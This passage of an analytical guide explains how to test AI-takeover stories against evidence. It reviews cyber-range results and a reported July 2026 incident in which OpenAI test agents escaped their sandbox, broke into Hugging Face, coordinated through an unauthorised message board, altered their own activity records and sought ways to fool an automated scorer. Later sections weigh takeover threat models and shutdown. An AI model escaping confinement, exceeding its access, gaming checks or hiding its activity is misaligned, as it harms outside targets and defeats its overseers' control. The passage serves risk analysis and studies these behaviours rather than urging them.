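|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
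| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The GPT-5.5 results come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the Zero Energy results from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt at Zero Energy.

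Progress on a long attack can look sudden. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would complete the attack in 30% of attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 98.4% would double that to 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry them, but the arithmetic shows how a small gain in reliability can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

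*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the first two networks. Models got further by a roughly constant amount each time the researchers multiplied the available computing power, with no sign of levelling off. A model's failure with little computing power is therefore weak evidence that an AI with a whole data centre would fail, and many AIs in takeover stories have one.

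Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful Zero Energy attacks had a median cost of only about $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes. Both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen before in its ranges. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

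But the ranges leave some demands untested. The first two don't test Entry because, according to the AI Security Institute, they begin after the attacker has initial network access. Zero Energy's designers made a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though no logins. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't have demonstrated an attack from outside. None of the three networks had security staff watching, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. A coder can cite the ranges as evidence for Privilege and Spread, but they provide almost none for Concealment.

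Over two weeks, staff at the AI Security Institute also used several models to look for security mistakes in a test version of the institute's own research platform. The institute reports that they found several real ones. This is evidence that AI can do the Discovery part of Spread on a realistic target when people direct the work.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the strongest evidence available for most of the columns, because Hugging Face is a real company that hadn't agreed to a test, and nobody had told the agents to attack it.

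OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. On 8 July agents began escaping the environment, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's systems.

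METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains why. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The agents sought Hugging Face's files in case they contained clues about how the scorer worked. They were particularly concerned about a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented.

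The next table codes the attack from METR's account and from the technical report by OpenAI.

| Column | What the agents did | What limited them or helped them |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Searched for information and logins, and built tools that they shared | OpenAI supplied the computers |
| Entry | Used logins that Hugging Face users had exposed online, then flaws in the company's own systems | The users' carelessness |
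| Foothold | Set up a channel for sending commands to the systems they had entered | Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July |
| Privilege | Got full control of at least one production machine and administrator-level access to a cluster of machines | Some attempts to read more failed |
| Spread | Ran code on 41 "workers", which process datasets, and reached several clusters | Passwords and keys found along the way |
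| Concealment | Encrypted some of the data they took; a few altered parts of their own activity records | Hugging Face discovered the attack |
| Effect | Copied four private code repositories and some private data | A change they proposed to the company's code never went into use |
| Recovery denial | None against Hugging Face | They don't seem to have wanted it |

The agents went from running code in one worker to administrator-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face cut them off about two days after they first ran a command there, much sooner than the 14-day median in Mandiant's cases. OpenAI was slower, noticing the July activity on the 19th and connecting it with Hugging Face the next day. Its monitoring had already raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

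The effects in the Effect row are modest because the agents were trying to get information. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An AI with other aims could have used the same access to do more damage, but we can't tell from the incident how far it would have got before somebody stopped it.

### Seven hundred agents on one attack

The incident is also the best evidence so far on coordination, which a takeover by many copies of an AI would require. METR counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack.

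The agents divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments during the periods when it was active, and agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on to others. They adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work. Some agents with little time left ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would help the other agents. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved several of the group's results, though it also saw duplicated work and conflicts.

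All those messages attracted attention. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, heavy use by an earlier group of agents crashed one of OpenAI's internal systems. Staff investigated and found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff took the system offline on 5 July and blocked the ways out they knew about, but the tests resumed on 7 July, and within two days agents had found another.

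In a similar incident on 19 July, agents from a different model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal system. They then gained control of a cluster in OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began rebuilding the cluster. The agents got back in without keeping a program running in the meantime, which suggests that a clean-up has to cover stolen keys and stored files as well as malware.

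METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information, although METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report points out. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's technical report and didn't check its claims. The details of who did what may change, but both companies' records show that the break-in happened, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate it.

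### The evidence for each column

The marks in the next table are current as of early December 2026 and apply to an ordinary company with its own security staff. A story about a navy or an intelligence service would need stricter marks.

| Column | Strongest evidence | Target's defences | Human help | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Hugging Face, July 2026: found logins and built tools | Real company | OpenAI supplied the hardware | Partly met |
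| Entry | Hugging Face, July 2026: got in with exposed logins and software flaws | Real company, careless users | No direction; safeguards reduced | Met |
| Foothold | Hugging Face, July 2026: kept a command channel for about two days | Real company, which cut it off | No direction; safeguards reduced | Partly met |
| Privilege | Hugging Face, July 2026: administrator-level access | Real company | No direction; safeguards reduced | Met |
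| Spread | Hugging Face, July 2026: several clusters in under 13 hours | Real company | No direction; safeguards reduced | Met |
| Concealment | OpenAI, July 2026: agents unnoticed for 11 days | Monitoring that missed or misjudged the signs | OpenAI was running the agents itself | Partly met |
| Effect on data | Hugging Face, July 2026: copied private code and data | Real company | No direction; safeguards reduced | Met |
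| Effect on physical systems | Cooling Tower, May 2026: 3 of 10 attempts | Simulation without defenders | Initial access supplied | Partly met |
| Recovery denial | None in these cases and tests | | | Untested |

Four of the nine rows are "met", and all four draw on the Hugging Face incident. Zero Energy independently supports Privilege and Spread, and GTG-1002 entered several organisations under human direction. Only the Hugging Face incident supports entry without human direction, so a coder should be careful about extending that finding to targets whose users haven't left their logins exposed.

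### Which gaps in older stories have closed

Readers can now check a 2022 story's claim that an AI could carry out a step against what AI systems have done since, even if the story compresses that step and leaves out the details.

Shah and colleagues don't explain how the AI in their story hacks into "other computing systems". In Clymer's story, U3 "compromises data centers from the outside". An AI has now broken into an outside company without being told to, obtained administrator-level access and spread. For companies like Hugging Face, the main gaps in Entry, Privilege and Spread have closed. Much of the gap in how copies of an AI could work together, which Clymer covers with "obfuscated channels", has closed too. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from each other, but they found a way to communicate. They could all reach the same internal system, though, so this doesn't explain how Agent-5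 in *AI 2027* makes a deal with a Chinese AI on a network closed to outsiders.

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain's best AI a 1% chance, in December 2026, of running unmonitored work that people couldn't stop without shutting the computers down entirely. In July, OpenAI's agents did a great deal of unmonitored work, and some of them controlled a cluster. The agents fell short of Dean's definition because OpenAI could still remove their accounts and stop their runs, but they came close enough that 1% may already look too low.

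Shah and colleagues' sentence also requires the AI to run copies of itself on the computers it has entered, and that demand is still unmet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face continued to run on OpenAI's hardware. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and the attack soon faded. Clippy's training run on half a billion household devices also remains far beyond any training run done on volunteers' computers.

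There is still little evidence that an AI could carry out the attacks on the satellites and warship in Clymer's story. Cooling Tower suggests that an AI can learn to attack an unfamiliar industrial system, but nobody has published a case of one commanding a satellite or obtaining codes from a ship's safe. In the water company's story, an AI might now plausibly get from the contractor's system to the pump controllers. Nothing AI systems have done so far explains why the engineers still can't run the pumps by hand a month later.

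## From the finished table to a judgement about the story

A finished table shows which steps a writer left out and marks which of those AI systems have already carried out. Most readers also want to know how likely the whole story is. The obvious way to estimate this is to give every step a probability and multiply. This is valid, but the answer depends heavily on assumptions that may go unnoticed.

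### Combining the stages

The probabilities in this part are invented. Suppose an attack has seven stages, an AI has a 0.8 chance of getting through each, and its result at one stage doesn't affect its chances at the others. Its chance of completing the attack is 0.8^7, or about 0.21, so the attack will probably fail even though the AI would probably get through any single stage.

If the AI can try each stage twice and the tries are independent, both fail only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the AI has a 96% chance of getting through each stage and about a 75% chance of completing all seven. A second route to the same result helps as much as a second try, so a coder who overlooks an OR in the attack tree can badly underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

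Readers also seldom know how capable the AI in a story is, and this uncertainty affects every stage at once. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.99 chance at each stage, or weak, with a 0.61 chance. The average is still 0.8, but the chance of completing the attack is now:

(0.99^7 + 0.61^7) / 2 ≈ (0.93 + 0.03) / 2 ≈ 0.48

This is more than double the original 0.21, because getting through the early stages is evidence that the AI is strong. An AI that has got through three stages is probably the strong one, so its chance of getting through the fourth is about 0.92.

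Multiplying probabilities as if events were independent has done harm outside AI. The Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes the case of Steve and Sally Clark, whose two baby sons died suddenly about a year apart. The police charged them with murder, although there was no forensic evidence that either child had been killed. Two deaths in one family can share a cause, so the chance of both is higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

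An AI may also have many possible targets and need to succeed against only one. If it has ten, each with an independent 0.21 chance of success, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.79^10, or about 0.91. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how this kind of calculation can mislead in the opposite direction, since anyone who wants a high number can keep adding routes. A shared cause also matters here. If the AI is either strong against all ten targets or weak against all ten, a strong AI almost certainly succeeds at least once, a weak one has only a 0.27 chance of doing so, and the average falls from 0.91 to 0.64.

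All of these figures leave out the chance that someone catches the AI. Suppose the AI attacks its ten targets one after another, and every attempt at a stage carries a 5% chance of discovery. One discovery ends the whole operation, including attacks on other targets.

| Invented case | Chance of success if nobody can discover the AI | With a 5% chance of discovery at each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One try at each of seven stages | 0.21 | 0.15 |
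| Two tries at each stage | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Strong or weak AI, one try at each stage | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Ten targets, any one of which will do | 0.91 | 0.44 |

The risk of being caught most hurts the plan that relies on many targets. At each target, the AI has a 14.6% chance of succeeding, a 67.6% chance of failing quietly and moving on, and a 17.8% chance of being caught. Even with unlimited targets, it would succeed only 45% of the time, because in the other 55% it would be caught first.

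The result depends on what happens after a discovery. If each victim shuts the AI out but warns nobody, an AI with ten targets has a 0.79 chance of success. One discovery can also help many victims, as it did when FireEye publicly reported the SolarWinds backdoor. By contrast, OpenAI's staff saw an alert in June 2026 and let the tests continue. A takeover story should therefore make clear who would learn of a discovery and what they would do.

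### The dispute over multiplying steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) estimates the danger from AI by multiplying the probabilities of six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
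| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power against human wishes, but look attractive to use, are much easier to build than safe ones | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative and finds that the result ranges from about 1% with low inputs to about 40% with high ones. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Takeover stories are almost entirely about the fourth and fifth premises, so even a perfect table would not address most of this argument.

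Yudkowsky calls this style of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had done four of them. By Silver's estimates, Trump then had a 25% chance of doing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

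Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind such results. When people estimate the probability of later stages, they don't update enough, or at all, on the assumption that the earlier ones happened. They overlook other routes to the outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing more stages. The third error is a particular danger for coders filling in a table with eight columns, because they may give every column a middling probability.

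Nate Soares points out in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their overall estimate drifts towards 1 in 2^n. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. The effect is milder in Soares's own estimates, which come to 77% with three premises and 69% with six, though both are based on the same beliefs.

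Others defend the method. Yudkowsky had criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that each probability did assume the earlier steps had gone well, and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter who had worked on the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

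Carlsmith points out that an argument with few premises can hide steps that must all go right. Some claims do need many things to happen, such as a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. If several steps share a cause, Carlsmith recommends making that cause a separate premise. In Silver's case, this would have meant first asking whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner.

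That advice suits takeover stories well. The coder can choose two or three levels of AI ability, estimate every step at each level, and only then average the results, as in the example of the strong and weak AI. The coder can also check the total by splitting a step in two and estimating again. If the total changes much, it depends more on the layout of the table than on the story.

### Moves that nobody can foresee

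Some people who expect superintelligent AI reject this kind of analysis. They argue that a far more intelligent AI would win by methods that no human writer could have put into a story, so a missing step proves nothing. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't say which moves will decide the game, but can be confident of losing. Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), writes that a superintelligence's method would be "probably better than any specific plan we can come up with". According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans fighting such an AI to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army.

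The argument is right that a reader's failure to think of a method is weak evidence that none exists. But if the details of a story can't count against it, they can't support it either. A reader who accepts the argument believes in the takeover because the AI is so far ahead, and would believe in it just as much without the story.

The argument is also weaker for an AI that is only somewhat better than people, as many AIs in these stories are at the start. Carlsmith told Soares that takeover stories become harder to tell without something like unlimited hacking ability. Soares replied that unlimited hacking, along with advanced biology and unknown physics, would easily be enough. He may be right, but his reply doesn't cover what an AI with limited hacking ability could do.

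Chess is a rough test of how much skill can make up for a bad start. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by titotal, asked how many pieces the program Stockfish would have to give up before an amateur could beat it. With equal pieces, titotal's estimated chance of winning was one in 1.3 million, but without its queen Stockfish could no longer win reliably. An older essay, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, calculated that a missing queen would lower the program AlphaZero's rating by about 2,000 points, so a grandmaster should "reliably crush" it.

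Later programs did far better. Stockfish picks its moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply perfectly, so it doesn't set traps that only a human would fall into. Programmers then trained versions of another program, Leela, to play with missing pieces against fallible people. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost a match of very fast games to Leela by 9.5 to 4.5, even though Leela started each game without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that by December 2025 a person needed to be close to International Master strength to break even in fast games against Leela playing without a queen.

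So people who reasoned from the first programs greatly underestimated what skill could overcome. That should worry anyone who is sure an AI couldn't get past a particular obstacle. Skill still had limits, since Nakamura drew a match against Leela when it played without a queen. Most of these results also come from fast games, which leave people little time to think.

A real conflict differs from chess in some ways that could help an AI and others that could help people. Chess players take turns, whereas a fast AI could act many times before people responded. But Windows on Theory argues that people in a real conflict can use all the tools they have, while a chess player has only the pieces on the board. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* add that skill matters more in some games than others. Nobody, however intelligent, can beat a competent player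 at noughts and crosses, because the game has too few possible moves.

Some demands in a takeover story are like noughts and crosses in this respect. Sable's eight-terabyte file, for example, takes about 18 hours to send at one gigabit a second. If a story allowed only an hour, a brilliant AI might compress the file, find other connections or start sending it weeks earlier, but together these moves would have to make up the other 17 hours.

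| Demand | What a clever move could change | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer time | The size of the file, the number of connections, the starting date | How much each connection can carry |
| Physical access | Who goes to the machine and why, or whether it has a forgotten network link | Somebody or something has to reach a machine that is switched off and disconnected |
| Equipment | How much the AI needs and whose it uses | The AI has to run on something, and its plans may need factories, vehicles or laboratories |

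A coder can therefore judge a missing step by what it requires. If the step requires only knowledge, such as finding a flaw in a program, a very capable AI may well be able to do it, so the gap is weak evidence against the story. If the step requires a quantity of something or a physical object, the writer has to show that the quantity is feasible or that somebody could bring the object. Even a move that nobody foresaw would have to change the facts about the quantity or the object.

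### Takeover without a break-in

An AI doesn't need to break into anything if people give it what it wants. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes this route in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. The superintelligences ask for money, government support and factories. Investors give them money because the returns look enormous, and governments support them because they fear falling behind China. Alexander notes that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined, so it could buy factories.

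Alexander compares this with Willow Run, a bomber factory that the US government asked Ford to build during the Second World War. Three years later, it was producing a bomber every hour. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence could convert industry in about a year, which Alexander finds hard to believe but can't refute.

Alexander also treats persuasion as an ordinary skill that an AI could learn, perhaps beyond any human level, but thinks the scenario would change little without that ability. People in it already have strong reasons to cooperate. A sceptic who rejects superhuman persuasion therefore also has to challenge those reasons.

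People may give up control even more gradually. In "institutional compromise", one of Bollinger and colleagues' threat models, an organisation legitimately deploys an AI that then goes beyond what its operators intended. The researchers consider this the nearer danger because today's AI already has the abilities it requires. As an AI proves useful, its operators check its work less carefully, lose track of what it has done and let it make decisions they never meant to hand over, so the AI may not need to hide anything.

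An intrusion table can record some of this. The coder marks access as supplied if people knowingly give it to the AI, and as stated if the AI gets it by persuasion and the writer explains how. The coder should also check whether the person has the authority to give what the AI wants and whether anyone else has to agree. Persuasion also risks exposing the AI, since anyone it approaches might report it.

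But the table becomes uninformative when nearly every filled cell is supplied. Suppose the water company's manager gives the scheduling assistant control of the pumps, and the company keeps the arrangement because it saves money. Entry, Privilege and Effect are supplied, and most other cells are blank. The important events are human decisions, so the coder should list those instead.

| Decision | Why people make it | Who could reverse it |
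|---|---|---|
| Give the AI the pumps | It has cut the electricity bill for a year | The manager |
| Stop reading its weekly reports | Nothing has gone wrong | Any engineer with the time |
| Keep it after an engineer objects | Few staff remember how to run the pumps by hand | The directors or a regulator |

In this list the unexplained part is why the directors and the regulator do nothing.

To decide whether to drop the intrusion framework, the coder can cross out every break-in in the story. If the AI still ends up in control, the list of decisions should replace every column of the table except Recovery denial, which stays because people who gave an AI power may later try to take it back. If the ending no longer follows, the coder keeps the table for the events that need a break-in and uses the list for the rest. Takeovers that need no break-in are one reason nobody knows the minimum hacking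 skill, if any, an AI would need.

### Defenders who stand still

A table describes what the AI does at each date, but it may leave the defenders no more capable than they were at the start of the story. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this objection to the AI 2027 forecast in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He notes that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's abilities stay roughly the same, even though people in the scenario have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

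On hacking, Buterin accepts that an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws in the short term. But he argues that software developers with similar tools could find the flaws before releasing their programs, so defence should win in the end. He admits that this is more optimistic than the usual view among security experts. He relies partly on a trend in bug rates compiled by an AI research tool, which is thin evidence. A better argument is that if millions of superintelligent AIs couldn't write secure code for critical systems, they would be less powerful than the scenario assumes.

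Buterin's defence has three preconditions. The AI that takes over must not already control local police and other physical security everywhere. It must not be able to disable every region's defences at once by hacking. And it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. A good chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position, so Buterin doesn't require a clean human victory.

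Kokotajlo answers that the second-strongest AI wouldn't be on the human side. He imagines the leading companies buying, joining or crushing their rivals during 2028, so that AIs with the wrong goals develop nearly all the new technology. Demski adds that those AIs could fail to produce any defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor one. Kokotajlo also argues that even if France's power grid withstood every hack, France would still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. Alexander points out that open-source models in the scenario are a year or two behind, and the whole leap to superintelligence takes only about that long.

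Kokotajlo also concedes that slower progress would leave more time for defence, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the quick biological attack in the story. The ending in which the AI takes over also leaves out the merger of rivals, and Kokotajlo says "we don't really talk about it" there. A coder should mark the merger as skipped and record the later explanation separately. The omission matters because the disagreement with Buterin largely depends on whether any capable and trustworthy AI remains outside the leaders' control.

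Other commenters disagree about what such an AI could achieve. Tom Davidson thinks a company could ask human experts to list the best defences and become suspicious if its AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubts that employees would agree on what the omission meant. Davidson also thinks a trustworthy AI six months behind could still help, since building factories and other physical defences takes years. Kokotajlo fears that six months is too long. Lukas Finnveden warns that several untrustworthy AIs might work together against people, while Davidson suggests that one of them might betray the others for a reward.

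Kraus makes a similar complaint about Sable, which can prove the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends. In the story, companies still use Sable with hardly any safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and intelligence agencies blame its attacks on human hackers. In July 2026, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents within about ten days of their first commands there. The case supports Kraus's view that investigators would at least consider whether an AI was responsible, although those agents weren't trying to frame anybody.

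Coders can account for this objection by noting in each row what the defenders have at that date. If the AI learns to find flaws in March and other people get an equally good tool in September, a break-in in April needs much less explanation than one in December. The note should also include how long people need to install a defence, since a flaw remains exploitable until it is fixed, even if defenders have already found it.

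### "Just unplug it"

Sceptics tell stories in which the takeover fails because people switch the AI off, and these should be checked for missing steps in the same way. One, quoted in the discussion of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, has a rogue AI "caught early" while it still relies on people for electricity and servers. All the world's militaries combine against it, and a missile heads for its server farm at 800 km/h. The story assumes that the AI needs electricity, so that step isn't missing, but the defenders still have to do seven things.

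| What the defenders have to do | Code | What the story offers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the plot | Compressed | The AI is "caught early" |
| Work out that an AI is responsible, and which one | Skipped | Nothing |
| Agree to act together | Compressed | The militaries are "combined" |
| Find every machine that the AI is running on | Skipped | One server farm, with no word on how they found it or whether there are others |
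| Accept the loss of everything else on those machines | Skipped | Nothing |
| Destroy or disconnect them | Stated | A missile |
| Stop anyone from restarting a stored copy | Skipped | Nothing |

The only stated step is the one that needs the least explanation. Noticing the plot may be much harder. According to Bollinger and colleagues, many of the most useful traces are private records held by AI developers and cloud companies, and outsiders can see less as an AI moves from cloud services to its owner's machines. Defenders do have some help, according to the same research, because the most capable AIs mostly run through a few cloud providers, which could notice unusual traffic and cut it off.

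Finding every machine matters because people have to stop every copy of the AI. They can stop an AI in one building by cutting any one of its power, its network connection or its access to the hardware. If there are copies in 20 buildings, they have to succeed at all 20. Carlsmith mentions a case where people couldn't destroy every copy without shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. People might refuse to do that even if they were physically able to.

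If the defenders had a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of the seven steps (an invented figure), their chance of completing all seven would be only 0.48. The earlier warnings about multiplying apply here too. A government alert enough to notice the plot is probably also better at finding the machines, which would raise the overall chance.

Soares recommends breaking human survival into steps this way because people tend to list what the AI must get right and treat survival as the default. Carlsmith found the suggestion helpful but doubted that people would need every item on Soares's sample list. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly objects that Carlsmith's report breaks down how people avoid catastrophe instead of how they reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Unplugging one AI wouldn't achieve that state if somebody could build a similar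 one the next year.

The probabilities of the takeover and shutdown chains can't add up to more than 1, because an AI that people have shut down for good can't take over permanently. With the invented figures of 0.21 for the takeover and 0.48 for the shutdown, 0.31 is left for everything else, such as an attack that fails by itself or a long struggle that neither side wins. If a reader's numbers leave almost nothing for these other outcomes, at least one of the two probabilities is probably too high.

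### A checklist for reviewing a mapping

1. Check that the coders name the version of the story and of ATT&CK, and say where in the story their table begins and ends.
2. Read the quotation behind each "stated" step for a method, and the one behind each "supplied" step for a premise that covers it.
3. Trace the story's last event backwards without looking at the table, then compare the two lists of steps.
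4. Recalculate any file size, speed, price or date that the plot depends on.
5. For each demand marked "met", look up the model, the date, the target's defences and the human help.
6. If there is an overall probability, ask whether it allows for retries, other routes, shared causes and discovery. Split one step in two and see whether the total moves.
7. Look for what the defenders have learned or built by the date of each row.
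8. Cross out the break-ins. If the AI still wins, ask for a list of human decisions.
9. Ask for a table of the defenders' story, coded by the same rules.
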